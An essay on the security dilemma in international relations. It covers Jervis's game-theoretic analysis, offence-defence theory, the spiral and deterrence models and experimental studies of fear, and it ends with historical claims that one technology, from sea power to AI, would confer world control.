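# The Security Dilemma and Races to Control Transformative Technology

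## What is the security dilemma?

The security dilemma is a situation in which many of the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe. A government that fears attack builds warships or raises a larger army. Its neighbours cannot be sure what the new forces are for, so they arm as well, and the first government then has more reason to fear attack than before. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain how states can end up in an arms race, or a war, that none of them wanted.

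A race, in this sense, is competitive development in which each side speeds up because of what it believes the other is doing. Historians and strategists have interpreted the competitions over battleships, nuclear weapons and missiles this way, and the same reasoning now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. These arguments often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them.

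### Anarchy and fear

The dilemma starts from what political scientists call anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them, rather than chaos. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out that people who fear crime can put bars on their windows or move to a safer area, and only criminals have reason to object. States have few such harmless options. Britain long needed a navy that could protect its shipping lanes, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Between the world wars, the British statesman Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but Japan still had to consider what the British fleet could do.

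The security dilemma also depends on uncertainty about intentions. A government cannot directly observe what another intends, and even if it judges the current leaders correctly, they cannot bind their successors to stay peaceful. A state that completely trusts its neighbour today therefore still has to consider what the neighbour could do in ten years with the arms it is buying now.

The idea goes back to Thucydides, the Athenian historian who held that the truest cause of the war between Athens and Sparta (431 to 404 BC) was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides into English, turned the observation into an argument. In *Leviathan* (1651), he named three causes of quarrel among people with no common power over them: competition, glory and "diffidence", by which he meant distrust. Even a man content to live within modest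 bounds has reason to fear that his neighbours may take what he has, so his most reasonable course is to master them first. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone in awe. He proposed this for individuals but not for kings, whom he compared to gladiators watching one another with their weapons drawn. The British theorist Martin Wight, in *Gain, Fear and Glory*, took this kind of fear to be the prime motive in international politics and called it "a rational apprehension of contingent evil", which implies that calmer leaders would not remove it.

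John Herz (1950) gave the security dilemma its modern name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, which described a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". Groups that live side by side without being part of a larger political unit worry about attack, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. This makes the others insecure, and they prepare for the worst. The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield (1950) reached a similar view by studying past wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture reprinted in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, he argued that each side sees only the enemy's sins during a war, but that historians writing long afterwards often find two parties who were each half right, and behind them a "terrible predicament" that brought them into conflict. Herz thought that leaders who understood the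 dilemma could soften it, while Butterfield doubted that a frightened party could really feel the fear it causes in others.

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser (1997) judges that Herz identified the concept but did not develop it very far. Jervis did most of the development. His definition is close to the one given above: many of the means by which a state tries to become more secure "decrease the security of others". The word "many" leaves room for exceptions, which interested him. If anarchy is permanent and fear is reasonable, he asked, "why are we not all dead?" He answered that the dilemma is severe in some conditions and mild in others. That separates him from the offensive realists, who hold that states are safest when they are the most powerful and so seek ever more power.

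### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Jervis first approached the problem through game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each of two states either cooperates, by holding back on arms, or defects, by arming. Four outcomes are possible, and how the players rank them defines the game.

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if every man stays at his post. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. The temptation to defect is stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

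| Outcome, from one state's side | Rank in the stag hunt | Rank in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It arms, the other holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the other arms | 4 | 4 |

Only the top two rows differ, but the difference changes what a sensible state should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, arming gets a state its best outcome instead of its second best if the other side holds back, and its third best instead of its worst if the other side arms. Arming is better either way, so both sides arm and end up with their third choice, although each would have preferred mutual restraint. Trust doesn't help, because a player certain of the other's restraint would still arm.

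In the stag hunt, a player who was certain that the other would hold back would hold back too. Only doubt prevents this, and doubt is self-reinforcing. A hunter may suspect that another hunter does not understand the plan, will chase a rabbit if he sees one, or distrusts a third hunter. Once he voices his suspicion, the others have more reason to leave their posts, which gives him more reason to leave his own.

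The remedy therefore depends on which game two rivals are playing. In a stag hunt, inspection and reassurance may be enough if each side is sufficiently confident that the other will cooperate. How much confidence they need depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players have to change the payoffs or play repeatedly. Jervis noted that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt, because a player who cheats today loses the gains of later cooperation. For the same reason, it helps to break one large bargain into many small ones, so that no single betrayal does much damage. This remedy requires that no single round be decisive.

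On his account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the payoff in the bottom row, which is the harm a state suffers if it holds back while the other side arms. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, took a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, whereas Austria, with strong powers all around it, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. Austria's leaders need not have been greedier than Britain's, because Austria would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor revealed its intentions. The third row also matters. If both sides regard mutual arming as the worst outcome, perhaps because it would mean a ruinous war, the game becomes Chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it will stand firm and that the other must give way.

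A state also does not always know whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Glaser observes that a state that wants only security has stag hunt preferences when its rival wants the same. If the rival is greedy, meaning it would expand even if it felt safe, the same state begins to see value in expanding too, and its preferences become those of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of his colleagues in game theory objected that payoffs should not change with the type of opponent, and he conceded that a fuller treatment would need a game of several rounds. Even so, in practice, a government unsure of its rival's motives may also be unsure how highly to value restraint.

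### The railway to Seistan

Officials had been ranking outcomes in this way long before theorists wrote about it. Jervis found an example in a British army memorandum of 20 March 1903, written by W. G. Nicholson for the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy. Russia was expanding through Central Asia towards British India, and the question was whether to extend the railway from Quetta to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered three cases.

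- If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a "considerable defensive advantage" at considerable financial cost.
- If Russia built and Britain did not, Russia would gain a "considerable offensive advantage", also at considerable cost.
- If both built, the advantages would cancel out. Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before, but also no worse off, whereas in the second case it would be much worse off.

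He concluded that the balance of advantage lay with building the line.

Nicholson never mentioned a fourth case, in which neither side builds, and Jervis remarked that the omission strongly biased the analysis. By Nicholson's own reasoning, building on both sides would leave Britain where it already stood, minus the money, so mutual restraint was better than mutual building. The three cases Nicholson did consider cannot settle whether mutual restraint was also better for Britain than building alone, and with the fourth missing, nobody had to decide. If the British valued the defensive advantage above its cost, they were in a prisoner's dilemma and had reason to build regardless of what Russia did. If they preferred to keep the money, they were in a stag hunt, and the sensible first step was to find out whether Russia would hold off too.

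The missing option was not unusual, since both Britain and Russia could see the value of empty ground. Less than six weeks later, the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, wrote a memorandum for the same committee praising the "non-conducting" qualities of Afghanistan. He argued that as long as the country had few roads and no railways, Russia could not use its superior numbers where the British Empire was vulnerable. Some years later, when the two governments were negotiating the division of Persia into spheres of influence, the Russians asked for assurances that the British would not build threatening railways in the British sphere.

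Nicholson also called a railway's advantage "defensive" if the British built it and "offensive" if the Russians did. Geography may have justified this distinction, since a Russian line to Seistan would have carried troops closer to India, while a British one would have come nowhere near the Russian heartland. But a Russian staff officer might still have considered a British railway towards Central Asia offensive.

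### Offence, defence and four worlds

According to Jervis, a state's ability to protect itself without threatening others depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The second is whether observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones.

He divided the first into a question about money and a question about timing. The money question is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the answer is fifty cents, the state offsets a rival's extra dollar with fifty cents, the rival spends twenty-five if it responds in the same proportion, and the increases shrink with each round. If the answer is two dollars, each increase is larger than the last. The timing question is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait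 and respond to an attack. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war between governments that both hoped to avoid one, because each knows that the other has the same reason to hurry.

Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and those beliefs may be wrong. Before 1914, European governments remembered that Bismarck had won quickly and with small losses, and they expected the next war to go the same way. They signed up allies in advance and reacted sharply to each other's military budgets, and in the crisis of July 1914 they felt strong pressure to move first. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the combatants had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

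Van Evera, another political scientist, points out that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual. No defence against nuclear weapons works, but neither side gains by attacking because the other can destroy it in reply, so the effect is much the same as if defence had the advantage. The theory's central prediction, that wars are more likely when attack is easier, is open to dispute. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, asks whether offensive advantage must lead to worse outcomes, as a large literature has supposed, and Glaser cites James Fearon's finding that the frequency of war across broad historical periods runs against the theory.

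Diplomats have argued about the second variable, whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, for as long as they have discussed disarmament. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the talks between the wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Weapons that look defensive can indeed support an attack. Anti-aircraft missiles have to wait for the enemy to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its advancing troops. Hitler built forts as well as tanks, and his foreign minister explained in 1936 that once the forts were finished, France would be unable to enter Germany and the countries of Central Europe would have to reconsider their policies. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, had a sensible reply to de Madariaga's argument: some weapons are clearly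 offensive or clearly defensive, even if there is no fine line between the two. A fixed gun in a fortress, for example, is clearly defensive because it cannot be used to invade.

Where the distinction holds, peaceful states can recognise one another by the weapons they buy, and they get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones. They can also agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. Combining the two variables gives four situations, which Jervis called worlds.

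| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and may have to strike first. | The dilemma exists, but states can find security policies that are compatible. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get warning. | Doubly stable. |

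He thought the top right fitted most periods of history, since attack is usually harder than defence but armies that defend can generally also advance. His only example of the bottom left was hypothetical, with two nuclear powers both relying on missile submarines when submarines have become easy to hunt. Europe before the First World War came closest to the top left, the worst of the four, though he admitted that the theory does not easily explain how the powers got through several earlier crises without fighting. He wrote that the first decade of the twentieth century would have belonged in the bottom right, the safest, if leaders had understood the technology they already had. Where those years fall in the table therefore depends on whether one goes by what governments believed or by what their weapons could do.

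### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The security dilemma describes what happens between states that want only to be safe, but a government facing a rival has to judge whether the rival is such a state. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) compares two opposing views. According to the spiral model, rivals who both want only safety can arm against each other out of mutual fear. According to the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor who will exploit weakness and can be stopped only by strength.

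*The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes how war is supposed to start in each model. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another, expecting better behaviour. The other becomes angry or frightened, and so more belligerent. The first decides that its punishment was too mild and applies more, until two countries with only minor differences are close to fighting. In the deterrence model, the first state makes a concession, also expecting better behaviour. The other infers that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally refuses, the other does not believe it, goes too far, and sets off a war. Someone who accepts the spiral model will therefore advise conciliation, which leads to war in the deterrence model, while someone who accepts the deterrence model will advise threats and firmness, which lead to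 war in the spiral model.

The usual example of the spiral model is 1914, and the usual example of the deterrence model is the appeasement of Hitler. Neither fits perfectly. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) thought that the Second World War would have come even if each side had read the other correctly, and that judgements of intentions before 1914 may have been broadly accurate. The first case also influenced the second, because the British had concluded that the First World War was an avoidable misunderstanding and were therefore predisposed to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

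Jervis thought the two camps disagreed mostly about the particular adversary's intentions, and less about theory than the heat of their quarrel suggests. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists questions to ask about the adversary. Is the other state an aggressor, and does it know that it is one? Are its demands legitimate, at least in its own eyes? Is it strong enough to assume that any concession was a surrender to its threats? Would getting what it wants make it better able to take more? A yes to the last question is an argument for firmness even against a state whose present aims are modest, since its aims may grow with its means.

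History often doesn't settle whether tension between two countries rose because they misread each other or because each step revealed a conflict that was there all along. Jervis does not consider the worsening relations between the United States and Japan in the 1930s a spiral, though they look like a textbook case. In his reading, Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. Randall Schweller goes further and holds that there is no security dilemma at all once a greedy state is present, an objection that Glaser reports and rejects. A spiral can also occur without anyone making a mistake. Another MIT OpenCourseWare handout reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception, and treats separately the tragic kind that grows out of security competition itself.

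Jervis thought that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. People remember threatening acts because they are dramatic, but hardly notice conciliatory ones, such as the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War. Leaders who know that they mean no harm also tend to assume that everyone else knows it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, implied that any Soviet objection to the new NATO treaty would be a confession. He told a Senate committee that any nation which claimed the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

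Because no government can be sure of another's intentions, Jervis recommended policies that would not fail disastrously if a government guessed wrong. They had to be firm enough to stop an aggressor and reassuring enough for a state that was merely frightened. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how to design such policies. Richard Perle, then a Senate aide and later an assistant secretary of defense, had described an apparently simpler rule in 1974, which was that the United States should build up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. By this reasoning, if the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. This reasoning has nearly the same flaw as Nicholson's memorandum. Had the Soviets been frightened, an American buildup could have frightened them further and led them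 to build up in reply, leaving the United States less safe as well as poorer.

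## Why do people conclude that only strength can keep them safe?

Perle thought the only harm from an unneeded weapon was wasted money. Jervis thought that leaders who do not understand the security dilemma commonly reason this way. He linked this reasoning to the beliefs that military strength is the only route to security and that more of it always brings more security.

People often believe both that more arms always make a country safer and that nothing else can, but neither belief implies the other. A general may think that every extra division adds security and still value a good treaty. Someone who thinks treaties are worthless may also think that, past a certain point, extra divisions only provoke the neighbours. The two beliefs also lead to different mistakes. A government that thinks arms always help sees no reason except cost to stop buying them, and it overestimates how much security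 it can get. If it thinks nothing else helps, it will put little effort into conciliation or into addressing a rival's legitimate grievances.

One counterexample would be enough to disprove either the claim that a buildup always makes its owner safer or the claim that only strength can bring safety. Jervis gives a modest example of safety gained by other means. In the 1970s Ethiopia wanted guarantees that the Territory of Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the Territory replied that Ethiopia already had the best possible guarantee, because the Territory could not do without the revenue from the railway between them. Jervis did not think trade would work in every case, since the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two went to war.

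Few serious writers defend either belief so absolutely. They argue more narrowly that even a state that wants only to survive should try to become as powerful as it can.

### From survival to power

Hobbes made an early version of this argument in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, where he defended mastering one's neighbours first, which he called anticipation. He considered people equal in that the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others, so nobody is safe until no one is left who could be a danger. He thought defence alone would not protect a cautious man for long, because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it "farther than their security requires". A few such people are therefore enough to make everyone else seek conquests too.

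Hobbes himself saw that this applies less well to states, because their subjects can still work and trade behind the frontier and so escape the misery of individuals without a government. Jervis adds that states, unlike people, are not easy to kill, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation".

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer rebuilt the argument for states in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), and he did it without Hobbes's lovers of conquest. He made five assumptions:

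- No authority stands above states.
- Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
- Survival is each state's main goal.
- States think rationally about how to survive.

The list does not include a wish to dominate, but Mearsheimer derives one from it. Great powers fear one another because any of them could attack, any of them might want to, and nobody would rescue the victim. Allies may become enemies, so each state has to provide for its own safety. Rivals are least likely to attack a state that is much stronger than they are, so each state looks for chances to gain power at the others' expense. It cannot tell how much power is enough, because it has to allow for how strong its rivals may be in ten or twenty years. The safe course is to keep gaining power until no serious rival remains. "The best guarantee of survival is to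 be a hegemon", he wrote, meaning a state that dominates all the others in its system. He thought the oceans put domination of the whole world out of reach, and the realistic aim was to dominate one's own region and keep any other power from dominating its own.

In his theory of offensive realism, Mearsheimer expected states to weigh the costs of buying arms and sometimes hold back, so the theory does not imply that every purchase makes a state safer.

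### The defensive realists' reply

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shaped much of the later debate, shared most of these assumptions. He wrote that "the weak lead perilous lives". But he thought states should care more about keeping their position than maximising their power, because a state that grows too strong frightens the others into joining against it. Seeking too much power therefore makes a state less safe, which is the central claim of defensive realism.

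After 1871, Bismarck wanted to preserve the status quo, but his earlier wars had left so much mistrust that other powers were reluctant to help him. Mearsheimer argues, however, that threatened states often leave it to one another to resist, which gives a determined power an opening. How often a coalition forms in time to stop such a power is a historical question that logic alone cannot settle.

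Expansion can also create new things to defend. Balfour complained that about every five years he found "a new sphere which we have got to guard", supposedly to protect the gateways of India. He said the gateways kept moving further from India, and he did not know how far west the General Staff would take them.

Defensive realists also deny that one state's safety must come at another's expense. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other bought arms. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. The United States would lose some power to coerce, but the Soviet government would find it easier to cooperate if it had less to fear from an American strike. Glaser made the general point in the title of an earlier article, "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help".

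Glaser also found a gap in the usual account of how arming backfires. Suppose one state buys a hundred tanks and its neighbour buys a hundred in reply. The first state has spent money and lost its new advantage, but as Glaser observes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, that does not explain why it should be less safe than before. The purchase must also make the neighbour more dangerous, which it can do by changing what the neighbour believes. If the neighbour thinks the first state may already know that it has nothing to fear, then fear may not explain the tanks, and greed becomes a more likely explanation. Glaser credits the political scientist Andrew Kydd with formally modelling this process.

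The deepest disagreement is over what a government should do when it cannot be certain whether it will be attacked. Mearsheimer's case for building strength rests mainly on the mere possibility of attack. Glaser objects that uncertainty is not evidence of hostility, and that assuming the worst can produce needlessly provocative policies. A 1 percent chance of attack and a 50 percent chance both leave a government uncertain, but the second justifies a larger army.

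The dispute continues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026), which argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If so, the mild conditions on which defensive realists rely would be rare. Those conditions depend largely on the offence-defence balance, and *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) reports that some critics think nobody can define or measure that balance. At a conference in 2000, one of these critics, Dan Reiter, said it was time to give up on the theory. Lynn-Jones preferred to split it into several theories.

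Schweller's objection applies to both schools. He argued that if every state wanted only to be safe, none would have a reason to attack, and they would have little to fear. Any real danger must therefore come from a greedy state, and he saw no dilemma in that case either, because states are right to arm against one. Hobbes had avoided the first part of this objection by including people who enjoy conquest.

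The objection would succeed if states knew each other's motives. They do not, so two harmless states can each arm in case the other is greedy. Schweller is still right that something must cause the fear. If greedy states had always been very rare, a government that assumed it was facing one would be mistaken, and its fear would need an explanation other than anarchy.

### When strength is the right answer

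*Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) gives the standard advice to deter a greedy state. Jervis treated Britain's misreading of Hitler as a warning that a government alert to other states' fears is more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. Conciliation would have suited a peaceful Germany, but with Hitler it "helped destroy Europe".

France had the opposite problem. In the years just after the First World War, it kept a larger army than Britain and moved quickly against any German assertiveness. Jervis thought this may have created needless hostility. If so, France's firmness would have been better suited to Germany in the 1930s, while Britain's conciliation would have been the better policy in the 1920s.

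Strength also matters more when attacking is much easier than defending, because a state that waits may not survive to respond. Geography can have the same effect. Before 1914 Germany was on bad terms with both France and Russia and could not hold off the two together. Jervis concluded that even a contented Germany would almost have had to plan, as the real one did, to defeat one of them quickly before turning on the other. Glaser lists further reasons for a peaceful state to buy forces that can attack. It may have distant allies to protect or lost territory to retake, or it may want to deter an invader by threatening a counterattack. Such forces will alarm the state's neighbours whatever the reason for them, even when the state is right to want them.

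A security dilemma is difficult to recognise even in hindsight. Jervis recalled in *Psychology and Security* that over the years he had given different answers about whether each side's search for security had driven the Cold War.

Both schools tend to assume that easier attack is bad for everyone. Trager, with R. Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe, challenges this with a model of two identical states. In its simplest version each state has resources worth 1 in every period and spends *a* of them on arms. The two disagree over issues worth *g*, which they split evenly in peacetime. A war eliminates the loser. The winner takes all of *g*, gains *m* from ruling the loser's territory, pays *c* for the war and never has to buy arms again. If *p* is the chance of winning and *d* is how much a state values the next period relative to this one, the payoffs imply that war is better than peace when

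*p* × [*g* − *c* + *d*(1 + *m*)] > *g*/2 + *d*(1 − *a*)

Arms spending reduces the value of peace, which is on the right side. For example, if *g* = 0.4, *c* = 0.1, *m* = 0.5, *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.6, the left side is 0.99. If each state spends a tenth of its resources on arms, the right side is 1.01 and peace is slightly better. If each spends a fifth, the right side falls to 0.92 and war is better.

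In the fuller versions of the model, where states choose how much to arm, their welfare first falls and then rises as attack becomes easier. They do best when defence is so strong that a few arms deter everyone. They do worst in the middle, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but short, and states spend less on arms because a larger army makes less difference than striking first. The paper's examples include Japan, where more than a century of fighting among hundreds of small states ended once new weapons and military organisation let a few warlords conquer and hold large territories, and the long peace of the Edo period followed.

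This gives only limited support to the view that states should seek strength. The U shape describes what a state can expect before it knows who will win. The loser in the model gets nothing, so that expectation would be little comfort to a government whose main goal is survival. Trager and his co-authors also warn that leaders have often overestimated how well an attack would work. Germany expected a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941, as Iraq did over Iran in 1980. They add that states would do better to unite by agreement than by conquest.

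### Senator Connally's burglars

Jervis pointed to two linked failures of empathy to explain the appeal of ever more strength. Leaders do not see that their own weapons alarm others, so they miss that others may be arming out of fear. They then take any objection to their weapons as proof that the objector is aggressive.

Acheson made his remark about the guilty who flee during an exchange of this kind. Senator Tom Connally had asked him whether a nation had any cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning an attack. Acheson said that it had none, and quoted the proverb. Connally liked the illustration and added that when a state passes a law against burglary, only burglars and people getting ready to be burglars need worry about it. Acheson agreed that an innocent man would not worry about the penalties.

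Comparing an alliance against aggressors to a law against burglary leaves out anarchy, the absence of an authority above states. A burglary law also binds the people who pass it, and a court decides who is a burglar. An alliance decides for itself whom to treat as an aggressor, and its members keep weapons they could use for other purposes.

By the 1970s, Jervis reported, most American decision makers had come to accept that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack. He thought this partly explained détente, the easing of tension between the two countries. In one survey, 36 per cent of military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only over whether the Soviets wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

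Americans and Russians misperceived each other during the Cold War. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a visit to the Soviet Union around 1960 by the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who could hold a conversation in Russian. He found that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them".

### Seeing through the rival's eyes

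Asking people to imagine the rival's point of view is an obvious remedy, but it can make them favour escalation. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this in parallel survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States. In both countries they found the pattern that the security dilemma implies, especially among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed which policies people preferred, often towards escalation. They argue that it can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals. Someone who already believes that the rival is hostile may imagine the rival thinking hostile thoughts.

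In *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed people in the same two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that ought to reduce fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the other side faces the same dilemma. None of these prompts easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

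Based on findings like these, Abbe recommends "perspective seeking," which means looking for information that could prove one's assumptions wrong. She argues that competition makes an accurate picture of the rival more valuable but also strengthens the biases that distort it.

### Fear in the laboratory

Real rivals have histories and conflicts of interest, which make it hard to isolate the effect of fear. Experimenters can remove both. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) devised a game in which two players can attack each other but neither gains by it. An attack hurts the attacker a little and the victim a lot. Both do best by leaving each other alone, so the game resembles a stag hunt. A significant proportion of players attacked anyway. When the groups were arbitrary, it made no difference whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group or another. *Intergroup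 Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), by the same three researchers, repeated the game with 176 participants and found that fear, but not spite, promoted attacks between groups.

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes an experiment with higher stakes. Two players built up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, received much lower payoffs afterwards and could no longer strike back. Four versions of the experiment separated the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. Abbink and de Haan found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, so players were guarding against a motive that hardly any of them had. Mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility.

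Players' nationality affected whom they attacked in the pre-emptive strike game, although arbitrary group labels had not. Gries's *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict* reports results from 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment on preventive war, in which one side attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A declining player had to accept a rising player's offer or fight, knowing that its chance of winning would be lower in the next stage. Players fought less when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could commit itself, and when they could communicate or met repeatedly. Changing the players' situation reduced fighting in these games,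 whereas prompting Chinese and American respondents to reconsider had done little to reduce their fear. However, the players were strangers with no earlier quarrel.

Becoming stronger may not relieve the fear. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Caleb Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was about to build a nuclear bomb. All of them read that the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using it against them. Some, chosen at random, read that their country was much more powerful and that an attack had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the programme. The others read that the two countries were about equal and that the chance was 10 per cent. Those leading the more powerful country saw the neighbour as more threatening than the others did.

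A similar experiment with 1,434 American adults added a weak country for comparison. Leading a powerful country instead of a weak one raised belief in the neighbour's aggressive intentions by 0.24 on a seven-point scale, and support for attacking its nuclear sites by 1.21 on a ten-point scale. The larger effect is easy to explain, since people naturally prefer an attack that is likely to work, but better odds of success are no evidence of what the neighbour intends. The effect on perceived intentions is small, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if power made people feel safe. Pomeroy attributes it to people relying more on intuition when they feel powerful.

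Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, found that intuition also leads people towards firmness. Americans who had to decide quickly chose more forceful responses to a challenge, while those who had to think carefully became more cooperative. They suggest that quick retaliation protected people in the distant past, because someone who stops to calculate looks less determined. Their experiment does not test that history, but it does suggest that giving a leader more time may help even where asking the leader to imagine the rival's view does not.

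Ministers usually decide in groups, with expert advice. In three large experiments in 2022, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases associated with hawkish choices, whether or not the group had a leader. Ministers are also not a representative sample of the public, but Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens in a separate analysis that year, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between them.

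## When does one technology seem to give control of everything else?

In Mearsheimer's account, great powers gather strength over decades and from many sources. They have a more urgent reason to seek it if one technology would supply all of it at once. A controlling technology is one that people believe gives its holder power over everyone who lacks it. If a rival is about to get one, Jervis's remedies for the security dilemma stop working. A state can't wait to see whether it has been cheated, because by then it may be too late to respond, and it can't split an agreement into small steps, because one step decides everything.

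### From the sea to artificial intelligence

In an essay on the invention of ships, published in 1650 after his death, Walter Raleigh wrote that whoever commands the sea commands trade, and whoever commands trade commands the riches of the world, "and consequently the world itself".

The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan's *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890) became the classic argument for large navies, but he claimed less for sea power than the slogans later attached to him suggest. In an 1892 sequel he wrote that British ships, which Napoleon's army never saw, "stood between it and the dominion of the world". He credited the navy with stopping another power from ruling the world, not with enabling Britain to rule it. British history fits this claim better than Raleigh's. For most of the century after Trafalgar no fleet could match Britain's, yet Britain needed allies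 to defeat a large army on the Continent and could not stop German and American industry from overtaking its own.

The British geographer Halford Mackinder thought railways were ending the advantage of ships. In *Democratic Ideals and Reality* (1919) he argued that whoever rules East Europe commands the Heartland, the interior of Eurasia that navies cannot reach. Ruling the Heartland would in turn give command of the "World-Island" of Europe, Asia and Africa, and so of the world. The Soviet Union came close to testing this argument, since it dominated East Europe and most of the Heartland for more than forty years after 1945, but it never gained the rest of the World-Island and collapsed in 1991.

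Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, wrote in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that winning command of the air "means victory". He expected bombers to wreck cities so thoroughly that civilians would make their governments surrender before armies had done much fighting. In the Second World War, British and German civilians endured years of bombing, and German arms production kept rising until 1944. Air superiority helped the Allies enormously, but they still had to invade Germany. Japan fits Douhet's prediction better because it surrendered before any invasion of its main islands, although it was also under naval blockade and Soviet attack.

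In January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Senator Lyndon Johnson told his fellow Democrats that "control of space means control of the world". He imagined "masters of infinity" who could cause droughts and floods, and divert the Gulf Stream. Nobody has acquired such powers. Satellites became indispensable for spying and communications, but both superpowers had them.

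Vladimir Putin applied the idea to AI in September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever leads in the field "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's version from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not specify what winning consists of.

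The earlier claims had some basis, since the sea, the air and space all turned out to matter a great deal. The usual mistake was to assume that something necessary for winning was also enough to win. Most of the claims were also warnings from people who wanted their own country or service to spend more. Douhet was campaigning for an independent air force, and Johnson for a larger American space effort.

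This record is a reason to doubt the claim about AI but doesn't refute it. There are only a handful of cases, and none of the earlier technologies could do research. The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted four years.

### Four conditions

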